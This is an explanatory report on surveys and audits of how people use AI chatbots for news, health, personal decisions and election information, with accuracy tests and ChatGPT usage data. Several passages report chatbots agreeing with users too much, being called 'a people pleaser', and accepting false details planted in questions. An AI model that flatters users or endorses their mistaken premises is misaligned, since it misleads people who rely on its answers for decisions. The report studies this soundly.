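The same calculation is harder for social media and search. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) reports that 54% of people across the whole survey got news from social media and video platforms. If the share was similar in the 27 markets, about 31% of those users always or often clicked through, a smaller share than among chatbot users. This estimate is rough because the 54% includes video platforms and covers more markets. Search users would click through at the same rate as chatbot users if 43% of people in the 27 markets got news from search, and at a lower rate if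 more did.

Differences between countries can mislead in the same way. Only 1% of people in the UK said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 8% in South Korea, but South Koreans are also more likely to use chatbots for news.

The 44% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. Records of actual clicks are a better guide. The reasons people gave for clicking are still informative. The most common reason on all three platforms was wanting more detail, though fewer people gave it for chatbots (51%) than for search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users were more likely to click to verify the news or find out about the source, so some of them are evidently checking.

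### The United States

Americans' use of chatbots for news has grown too. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9% got news from them at least sometimes in August 2025. A year later the share was 15% (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Each survey covered more than 5,000 adults, so the 6-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The polling company Verasight offered the same four answer choices in July 2026 and found somewhat higher use (*AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*, 2026).

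| Survey | Date | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | August 2025 | 2% | 7% | 16% | 75% |
| Verasight | July 2026 | 4% | 15% | 20% | 61% |
| Pew | August 2026 | 3% | 12% | 20% | 65% |

The difference between Pew and Verasight probably has little to do with AI, because Verasight's respondents also reported getting more news from other online sources. For example, 75% got news from social media at least sometimes, compared with 59% in Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Verasight seems to have reached people who follow more online news in general, or who describe their habits more generously.

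In February 2026, between its two August surveys, Pew asked about news as one of several purposes for using chatbots, and 13% of adults said they used chatbots for news. That is between the shares who got news from chatbots at least sometimes in the two August surveys (9%, then 15%), and well below the shares who did so at least rarely (25%, then 35%). People who rarely get news from chatbots apparently don't count it as one of their uses. A headline could correctly give the share of Americans who got news from chatbots in August 2026 as 15% or 35%, depending on whether it included these people.

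Only 1% of Americans named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news in August 2026, compared with less than 1% a year earlier. Pew also asked 3,560 adults in December 2025 where they turn first to learn more about breaking news. Only 1% named chatbots, including just 2% of adults under 30, while 36% named their preferred news organization and 28% named a search engine (St. Aubin, 2026, *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*).

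These survey questions about chatbots would miss the AI summaries people read when they use a search engine. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns its summaries off for certain news searches, particularly about breaking news, but shows them for background questions about the same events.

Pew's figures don't show chatbots displacing other online sources of news. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who at least sometimes get news from search rose from 63% to 70%, and the share for social media rose from 53% to 59%. The share for news websites or apps barely changed, at 66%. But a person can visit a news site less often and still answer "sometimes," so a question like this would detect displacement only after it had gone quite far.

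In August 2026, 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, up from about half in 2025. According to Plainspoke's *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026), a newsletter that summarized the results, 29% found it easy to tell what was true, up from 24% the year before. Another 36% found it difficult, and 34% were not sure.

The 57% may reflect chatbots making more mistakes, people asking more questions and so running into more mistakes, or people getting better at noticing them. In 2025, 59% of users under 30 said they at least sometimes saw inaccurate news from chatbots, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. The older users probably asked less or noticed less, since it seems unlikely that they got better answers.

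### Information about the government

Another American poll seems to show that 11% of adults get news from chatbots every day, far more than the 3% who told Pew they often do. The poll is by AP-NORC, a research center that the Associated Press runs with NORC. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the poll's summary slides, reports that use of "AI chatbots and AI-powered search results for news" nearly doubled, from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

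AP-NORC asked people how often they get "information about the government", rather than news, from a list of sources, one of which was an AI chatbot. The 11% are people who get it from a chatbot at least once a day. The chatbot item did not include AI search results. Government information could include news about Congress, but also how to renew a passport or which tax form to use.

The full results show how much the choice of cutoff matters.

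| How often people get information about the government from an AI chatbot | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a day | 6% | 11% |
| At least once a week, but not daily | 6% | 11% |
| Less often | 18% | 27% |
| Never | 69% | 51% |

The share of people who used a chatbot for news at least weekly rose from 12% to 22%, and the share who had never done so fell by 18 points. Each poll included only about 1,000 people, so the 18-point fall is stronger evidence of growth than the 5-point rise in daily use.

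More people use chatbots for government information daily than trust them highly. Only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots told them about the government, up from 3% in 2024. Even if all of them were daily users, more than a third of daily users would lack that level of trust. The same pattern holds for social media, which 42% of adults used every day for government information but only 12% trusted highly. People evidently use sources they doubt when those sources are convenient, so low trust in a source is weak evidence of low reliance on it.

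The share of adults who were not very or not at all confident that information from AI was reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Most of the change was toward being "somewhat confident", a group that grew from 30% to 41%. Only 9% were extremely or very confident in 2026. The share of adults who thought AI chatbots' results were always or often factual doubled from 8% to 16%, close to the 18% who thought the same of reporting from the media.

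This growing confidence doesn't seem to come from careful checking. AP-NORC found that only 20% of adults thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, while 42% found it difficult. Some people use chatbots to check the news, and 4% named a chatbot as the first place they go to find out whether news about the midterm elections is true, up from less than 1% before the 2024 election. An internet search was still by far the most common answer, at 37%.

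### Testing chatbots on the day's news

Whether people's confidence is justified depends on how accurate the answers are. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of six AI models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top stories from six regional BBC services. Each day, one of Google's models wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service from those stories, for a total of 2,100 questions. All six models could search the web and answered every question.

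The average accuracy was 88%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%) and GPT-5 (85.0%). The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 69.0%. The questions asked for precise details, such as the time and place of a car crash in the Indian city of Kanpur, and many of the stories were only hours old. Without web search, the models got 51% to 61% of the English-language questions right.

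People usually ask about the news without supplying five possible answers. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The strongest models lost 11 to 13 points. Someone who asked five such questions a week would get about 13 wrong answers a year from a chatbot that was 95% accurate, and about 75 from one that was 71% accurate. However, everyday questions may be easier than these.

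Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, and every model did worst in Hindi. The models wrote Hindi fluently but often failed to find the right article, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. A BBC Hindi story put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. A model that relied on the English sources got the question wrong. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi ran more local stories, which models find hard in any language. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favored English sources.

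Across all languages, more than 70% of errors happened because a model found no useful source or found one with different details, and only about 3% happened because it misread the right source. These errors are hard for users to notice because the answer is plausible and may match a real article. Citations don't help much, because the models that cited sources most often were not reliably the most accurate. Asking a second chatbot would not always help either, because models from all four companies made similar substitutions in Hindi.

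The models did far worse when a question contained a mistake. The researchers altered a detail in some of the English questions, for example by crediting a statistic to the wrong organization, and added an answer option for insufficient information. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers tried only 100 of these questions per model and designed them to mislead, so the models probably do better on everyday questions. But people misremember the news, and a chatbot that accepts their mistake can make them more sure of it.

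The test is a limited guide to what people experience. BBC stories are prominent online, so models might do worse on a small local newspaper's reporting. The researchers had no human comparison group, so they could not tell whether people would have done better by searching for themselves. They tested the versions available in February 2026, and newer ones may be more accurate. They also tested only factual questions, although many people ask chatbots to summarize stories or judge whether a source is reliable. A summary can mislead by what it leaves out even if every fact in it is correct.

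## Surveys of AI advice on health, personal decisions and voting

A chatbot's wrong answer about a rash, a lease or a ballot can do harm quickly because the person asking is usually about to make a decision, whereas people who ask about the news often do nothing with the answer. About a third of American adults now use chatbots for health questions. Far fewer said they were using them for information about the 2026 elections.

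### Who asks about health

Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults about chatbots and health between June 22 and 28, 2026. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and nearly all of them gave more than one. A quarter of adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares used them to understand lab results or to learn more about treatments or a doctor's diagnosis. Speed was a reason for 28%, low cost for 22%, and discomfort about discussing the subject for 18%. Chatbots helped 15% decide whether to see a doctor.

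In Pew Research Center's February survey, only 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice. Four months of growth can't explain much of the gap between that and the June survey's figure. The June survey gave people eight chances to say yes, and someone who pastes in her blood test results may not think of that as seeking medical advice. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), a news report, misreported the 20% as a share of chatbot users rather than of all adults.

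Polls that repeat the same question measure growth better. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found in May that 29% of adults used AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in June 2024. The May poll surveyed 2,480 adults and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March. In the year before the poll, 29% had asked AI about their physical health and 16% about their mental health; 32% had asked about at least one. Over the same period, 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. AI may have replaced some visits to the doctor, but for most people it had not replaced them all.

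Pew found that Asian Americans, adults under 50, graduates and people with high incomes were the most likely to use chatbots for health. Among adults more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited. KFF found smaller differences by income and education, with about three in ten people in each group using AI for health monthly. Perhaps graduates are more likely to have tried using AI for health but not much more likely to use it regularly.

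In KFF's earlier poll, 28% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 8% of those 50 and older. The share was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults, whereas use for physical health did not differ by insurance status.

### What people do after a health answer

Nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health is at least somewhat satisfied with them. In Pew's survey, 47% of these users found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful, and 5% found it not very or not at all helpful. Users in KFF's survey were less enthusiastic. Although 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with answers about physical health, only 19% were very satisfied.

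Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because a patient usually can't tell whether a plausible diagnosis is right. People who found chatbots useless may also have stopped using them. But many users evidently take the answers seriously. KFF found that 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. About two-thirds said they used AI at least partly because they thought its information was as reliable as a health care provider's.

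Among people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional. This means about 12% of all adults asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up, and about 9% did the same for their mental health.

Young adults were the least likely to follow up with a doctor. KFF found that 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked and then not seen a doctor. So nearly six in ten of the young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Young people are generally healthier, so many of their questions may not have needed a doctor.

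These figures don't show whether AI kept anyone away from a doctor. A person who asks how long a cold lasts has no reason to make an appointment. A follow-up visit also doesn't show that someone was checking the AI's answer, since 28% of users said a major reason for turning to AI was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. The riskiest answers are probably those about whether to seek care. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that her chest pain is harmless, she may never see a doctor who would have caught the mistake.

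### Money, law and relationships

Few surveys ask about AI advice on personal decisions. The most detailed recent one is *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), from Elon University. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 US adults who use the internet from its opt-in panel and found that 27% had used AI socially in the previous six months. It then questioned 1,000 of these social users in detail.

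The survey counts people as "AI companion users" if they have used AI for any of seven purposes, so the term includes many who are not looking for company. Entertainment was by far the most common purpose, at 66%, and asking ChatGPT for a limerick would qualify. Only 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, and 9% had used AI for romantic chat.

The survey also asked these users which major decisions and parts of life they had explored with AI. Multiplying each share by 27% gives an underestimate for all internet-using adults, because the survey didn't ask these questions of people who use AI only for practical purposes, such as reading a contract.

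| Subject explored with AI | Share of social users | Minimum share of internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Health, fitness or lifestyle | 67% | 18% |
| Major financial questions | 41% | 11% |
| Career or education | 39% | 11% |
| Major family issues | 31% | 8% |
| Legal matters | 30% | 8% |
| Who or what to vote for | 11% | 3% |

"Explored" could mean anything from asking a passing question to deciding to sell a house, so these figures measure use rather than reliance. The answers about relationships depended heavily on the wording. Among social users, 53% agreed that they turned to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with people, but only 29% said they had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships. Some of the difference could be because the first statement also covers colleagues and strangers. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read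 to them, which would raise the first figure.

Seven in ten social users said AI gave them good advice, and 59% found it at least moderately helpful in making personal decisions. Fewer than half (46%) trusted its information and advice completely or a lot. About a third (35%) said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality.

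Excessive agreement could be particularly harmful in advice about relationships, because the chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel. It is also hard to detect, since researchers cannot check advice about whether to leave a husband the way they can check a legal answer against the law. They would have to agree on what good advice is before they could measure over-reliance on chatbots for such questions.

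People seem to want more warning about doubtful answers when health, money or the law is involved. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer, as did 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning. The share was 58% for relationship and family advice, about the same as for recipes and trip planning.

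### How many voters asked a chatbot

In polls before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the share of people using AI for political information ranged from 4% to 44%. The polls used different questions, and one was about future use.

| Survey | Date | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | April 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | About 44% |
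| National Conference on Citizenship | Not given | Having used AI to look up election information | About 40% |
| Change Research | May 2026 | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Pew | October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC | 2026 | Going to a chatbot first to check whether midterm news is true | 4% |

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. Fifteen percent chose a chatbot, far fewer than chose news articles (68%) or Google Search (62%), and 58% said they were very unlikely to use one. These figures measure what voters expected to do.

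The best figure for reported use of AI chatbots for information about the 2026 elections is Pew's 8% of US adults, or roughly 21 million people. Most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

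The share of people who had asked a chatbot was about half the share who planned to, but differences between the two polls could explain some of that gap. Change Research recruited people through digital ads and text messages, which may attract heavier internet users, and it left out adults who weren't registered to vote. Pew finished its poll more than two weeks before election day, and some people study their ballot only at the last minute. A survey taken after the election could show how many people followed through, but nobody seems to have published one by early December.

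The two highest figures cover more than this election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44% include people who rarely did so, and people who asked about a war or a new law rather than a candidate. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites the National Conference on Citizenship's figure of two in five. That question was about AI rather than chatbots, so the figure might include people who read an AI summary in search results.

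Asking a chatbot for information is also different from letting it choose. In Verasight's poll, 63% of adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Some voters do something in between, like Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how he spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it his principles and asking how the candidates compared. He knew it tended to agree with him and called it "a people pleaser."

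Caucus AI argues that even 15% of voters could decide a close race. That would require the answers to change votes, mostly in one direction. The voters who were easiest to sway may also have been among the least likely to ask a chatbot. Of people undecided between the parties, 9% expected to use one, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. But undecided voters expected to use every source less, so a single answer might influence them more.

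Many more voters could have seen AI answers above their search results, but the number is unknown, partly because Google seems to have treated election searches differently. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that from about February 2, 2026, Google often replaced its written summaries with a bare list of links when researchers asked about elections. In spot checks on the same days, Google still showed summaries for other subjects. The 60% of adults who read AI summaries in general is therefore a poor estimate of the share who read one about the midterms.

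### How auditors counted errors

Three audits tested the answers voters might have received. The error rates they found range from 0% to 22%, largely because the audits counted different things as errors.

States United, a nonpartisan organization that works on elections, collected 497 responses from ChatGPT and Google in September and October 2025 and another 402 in January and February 2026. The researchers marked a response inaccurate if any claim in it conflicted with a state's official election website. In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's were inaccurate, and in the second round none were.

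This probably overstates the improvement. The first round covered three basic questions in six states, while the second covered more questions in only three states. Google also switched to lists of links during the second round. Those lists made no claims that could be wrong, so they could hardly fail the test, which partly explains Google's perfect score. The study found no evidence that either company's product became less accurate.

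States United recorded missing information separately, as incompleteness. When researchers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers left out at least one declared candidate. The figure was lower for attorney general (35.7%) and secretary of state (28.6%). Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and more could still file, accounted for much of the incompleteness. A voter who relied on such a list might not learn about a candidate she would have preferred, even if every name on it was correct.

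ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its responses, and in 88.2% when researchers asked for the nearest polling place. That question named a state but no address, so ChatGPT could do little except refer people elsewhere.

Schaul and Duncan, writing for The Washington Post, set a harder task by asking six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. They analyzed more than 3,000 of the results. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides gave a wrong district and about 41% gave the right one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, counted the 48% as wrong answers, which makes the chatbots look about four times as inaccurate on this point as they were.

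Counting only wrong answers favors chatbots that don't answer. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, mainly because they usually gave no district at all. Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. Some guides also included contests that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude presented Wyoming's candidates for treasurer and superintendent of schools as rivals for the Senate.

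The results may not match what a typical voter would get, because sampling by county gives a remote rural county about as much weight as Los Angeles County. Most small counties lie entirely within one congressional district, which should make the question easier, so chatbots might do worse for people in cities.

For the third audit, the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting, says that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by making her miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

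That audit found far more errors than States United's second round. It ran close to the election, when deadlines matter most, and it included more chatbots. Claude and Copilot, which States United had not tested, produced three-quarters of the clear errors. But ChatGPT was also wrong about one time in ten, so the choice of chatbots explains only part of the difference.

If each of the 21 million people in Pew's 8% had asked one question about how to vote, a little over a million would have received an answer that could mislead them. This is only a rough guide to scale, because some people asked nothing about voting procedures, others asked several questions, and many presumably saw the right date elsewhere.

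Asking a second chatbot may not have helped much, because several of them drew on the same small websites. When ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, it repeated an error from a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop." The founder of another small site, the Ballot Brief, had used AI to gather its information. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%.

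### How many people check

In the survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified some AI answers but not all, 3.9% said they never verified them, and 1.4% said they always did. The survey excluded anyone who used AI less than once a month. It dates from May 2025, though the paper appeared in October 2026.

The question listed seven ways of checking, including looking at the AI's sources and discussing the subject with a friend. Someone who had ever done one of these would presumably count as checking, which is a low bar. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other people had said. Few people compared several chatbots.

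Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. On what appears to be a five-point scale, respondents leaned slightly toward agreeing both that they often double-checked answers (3.41) and that they didn't fact-check unless something seemed obviously false (3.12). Different people may have agreed with each statement, but many respondents probably have no clear idea of how often they check.

People probably overstate how often they check AI answers, as they do with other habits that sound responsible. They are also more likely to remember the time they caught a mistake than the many times they read an answer and moved on. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said she would click on a source, then added that she probably wouldn't if she were in a rush, because it meant extra work.

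Pew's browsing records, in which people clicked a source inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits, can be consistent with the 94.7%, because the 1% is a share of visits and the 94.7% is a share of people. Suppose everyone asked ten questions a week and checked one answer in 50. Each person would check about ten times a year and could honestly report doing so sometimes, even though 98% of answers went unchecked. A better survey question would ask people whether they checked the last answer they acted on.

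Evidence on whether people verify health advice from AI is more limited than some summaries imply. KFF's May report links people's confidence in judging AI and social media to how rarely they verify what they read, but its figures on verification cover only social media. Among people who used social media for health, 36% followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time. The closest figure for AI comes from an earlier KFF poll, in which 58% said they had followed up at least once in the past year. Because the two questions measured different things, the figures don't show that AI users are more careful.

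Confidence has grown along with use. In June 2024, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false information from a chatbot. By May 2026, 56% were confident that they could do so for health information, rising to 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly. Practice may have taught them to spot mistakes or made them more comfortable with AI, and a poll can't separate the two without testing whether confident people catch more errors.

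### When the alternative is no advice

Some people who don't check an AI answer have nobody else to ask. In KFF's earlier poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The two groups overlap, so between 19% and 37% of users gave at least one of these reasons. Among users under 30, 38% cited lack of access, compared with 6% of those 50 and older.

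Other obstacles to care show up less in insurance statistics. In a survey reported by PBS, about four in ten people who turned to AI for health wanted help outside normal business hours. About two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, and a similar share were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

For people without access to a doctor, chatbot advice should be compared with guessing or doing nothing. Suppose people choose correctly 85% of the time with a chatbot, 95% with a doctor and 60% with no advice. Using a chatbot then lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points for those who would otherwise have seen a doctor and raises it by 25 for those who would have had no advice. On these invented figures, chatbots improve decisions overall unless more than about 71% of users would otherwise have seen a doctor. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, though one missed heart attack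 could outweigh correct advice about many colds.

The people who gain most from AI advice are also the least able to correct it. An uninsured person who gets a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot is less likely to see a doctor who would contradict it. Similarly, several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor local races with little news coverage, where they might otherwise vote by party or skip the race. Thin coverage also gives the chatbot less information to draw on and voters less to check its answers against.

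Whether AI advice is doing good or harm therefore depends on how many people are using it in place of a better source and how many had no better source. Pollsters could find out by asking users what they would have done without a chatbot. KFF's questions about cost and access partly address this, but a person who couldn't easily afford a doctor might still have seen one.

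## Records of what people ask chatbots

Chatbot companies keep what people type, so studies of these records don't depend on users' memory or honesty. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week, roughly a quarter of them to seek information. In other collections of conversations, only a few percent appear to concern politics. In a sample from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had serious potential to distort someone's beliefs.

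### How software sorts messages that nobody reads

OpenAI uses language models to sort messages so that its researchers don't have to read them. For each month, the company samples 100,000 messages from adults' individual accounts and removes personal details. A model receives each message, along with earlier parts of the conversation for context, and answers fixed questions about it. These include whether the message was probably part of someone's work, whether the person was asking, doing or expressing, and which of 24 topics the message fits. OpenAI then merges the 24 topics into seven broad ones. It publishes the models' full instructions in the documentation for its Signals data.

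Before publishing the totals, OpenAI adds a small random amount to each count so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular message was included. This noise and random sampling error have little effect on worldwide figures. With a sample of 100,000 messages, sampling error changes a share of 24% by only about 0.3 percentage points. Figures for one topic in one US state are much less precise.

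The choice of categories matters more, because the "seeking information" share leaves out many questions people ask in order to learn something. That category covers specific facts, products and recipes, while health questions and tutoring count as "practical guidance." In OpenAI's examples, "What is regenerative agriculture?" is seeking information and "How do black holes work?" is practical guidance. Ana's question about her rash would be practical guidance, but her question about the ballot measure would probably be seeking information. The share of messages classed as asking is a better guide to how often people want an answer, but it also includes requests for advice on things like drawing up a budget.

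### The 2025 baseline

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, September 2025), still the most detailed study of ChatGPT's records, used the same instructions. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. Other accounts give about 1.1 million, probably because the study drew several samples and those accounts count only the main one, which ran from May 2024 to June 2025.

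Information-seeking rose from 14% of messages to 24% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *What OpenAI's Research Reveals About The Future Of AI Search*. Writing fell from 36% to 24%, and practical guidance stayed at about 29%. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were classed as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Asking had reached almost 52% by the end, so both figures appear in accounts of the study.

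By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who were sending about 18 billion messages a week. If 24% of those messages sought information, that is about 4.3 billion a week. The average user sent about 26 messages a week, about six of which sought information. The typical user presumably sent fewer, because a minority of heavy users raises the average. These counts also include follow-ups, such as asking what to use instead of butter after asking for a recipe.

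Messages seeking information grew faster than their rise from 14% to 24% of all messages suggests, because the total was growing too. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages grew 3.4-fold between June 2024 and June 2025, while other messages, which were 53% of the total at the start, grew about eightfold. These figures imply that total messages grew almost sixfold, so messages seeking information must have grown roughly tenfold.

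### What has changed since

In August 2026, OpenAI published *From asking to doing* (2026), which mainly compares ChatGPT use at work with use outside it. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it. Outside work, asking was still the largest category. Nearly three-quarters of messages were unrelated to work in mid-2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes no break in that trend, so asking is probably still the most common purpose overall.

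The fastest-growing topic was multimedia, mostly making and analyzing images, which reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. The August article gives no percentage for information-seeking but ranks it among the leading uses, with practical guidance and writing. Its share could have fallen as images became more popular, even while the number of questions rose. If each user still sent an average of 26 messages a week and 24% of them still sought information, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users by November would send about 7.4 billion such messages a week. This is a rough estimate because both assumptions are more than a year old.

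Among users who gave their age, the share of messages sent by those 35 and over rose in nearly every country in the year to mid-2026, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. This fits the survey evidence that AI use is spreading among older people.

### Whether people who quit are counted

OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day after six months, which seems to show that people use ChatGPT more over time. The strength of that evidence depends on how the company counted people who stopped using ChatGPT.

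OpenAI compared the number of messages each person sent in the latest 28 days with the number they sent in the 28 days after signing up. It excluded people who sent none in that first period, but does not say whether people who later stopped using ChatGPT count as zeros or are left out of the average.

Suppose 100 people join and each sends 20 messages in the first month. Six months later, 40 have quit and the other 60 send 30 a month each. Use has risen by 50% among the people who remain, but it has fallen by 10% across everyone who joined, from 2,000 messages to 1,800. If OpenAI did count quitters as zeros, the people who stayed must have increased their use by much more than 50%. With the same 40 quitters, they would be sending two and a half times as many messages as at the start.

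The finding also mixes the effect of experience with changes in the product. People who joined in November 2025 had been users for six months in May 2026, just after the new image generator came out, so some of them may have sent more messages because ChatGPT could do more. Comparing them with people who joined in May would help separate the two effects.

### How fast the number of users is growing

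ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 400 million in February 2025 to 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web. On July 28, 2026, The Information reported that the number was close to a billion, based on figures OpenAI had shared internally. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose about 11% in five months, from 900 million to a billion. At that pace, the number would grow about 1.3-fold in a year, far less than the previous year's 2.25-fold. But growth then picked up. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said on November 2 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

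| Period | Weekly users at start and end | Growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2025 | 400 million to 700 million | 3.8-fold |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 700 million to 900 million | 1.5-fold |
| February to late July 2026 | 900 million to about 1 billion | 1.3-fold |
| Late July to early November 2026 | About 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 2-fold |

Growth slowed mainly in mid-2025, well before OpenAI missed its target. From February to November 2026, weekly users grew at a rate of about 1.5-fold a year, the same as in the preceding seven months. Growth was slow in spring and fast in autumn, which may partly reflect the school year, since tutoring accounts for about a tenth of messages. Comparing the same season in different years is therefore safer. Weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in early November 2026, which is also roughly 1.5-fold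 a year.

The number of people who start using ChatGPT each month has been fairly steady. It added about 42 million weekly users a month in the year to February 2026 and about 37 million a month from then to November. Because the total kept growing, these gains were a shrinking percentage of it.

Soon after the 2025 study appeared, Search Engine Journal projected that ChatGPT would pass 1.13 billion weekly users between December 2025 and August 2026, assuming constant monthly growth of between 4% and 12%. Even 4% was too high, because ChatGPT still had only about a billion users in early September 2026.

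These figures are round numbers from a company with an interest in large ones, and they don't always agree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said about 800 million in April 2025, but the company's study put the number at 700 million three months later. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users," but the statement quoted by CTV News did not specify weekly users. Monthly counts are higher, and ChatGPT had already passed a billion monthly users in June. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives the latest count, "over 1.2 billion" weekly users in early December, including more than 100 million who pay. That could mean growth slowed again after November or that OpenAI repeated an older figure.

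### What people ask about politics

OpenAI's 24 topics don't include politics, so the best evidence on political questions comes from conversations that users allowed researchers to publish or made public themselves. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analyzed 4.30 million such conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 and found political content in 3.9%.

Most of the conversations, about 3.2 million, come from WildChat, a free version of ChatGPT whose users agreed to have their messages collected. Another million come from a site where people compare AI models, and about 129,000 are conversations that users shared through public links. Political content appeared in 3.3% of the WildChat conversations, 3.9% of those on the comparison site and 18.7% of the shared ones. People probably choose to share conversations that they expect to interest others, so the 18.7%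 figure is weak evidence about private use. None of the three is a representative sample of AI users.

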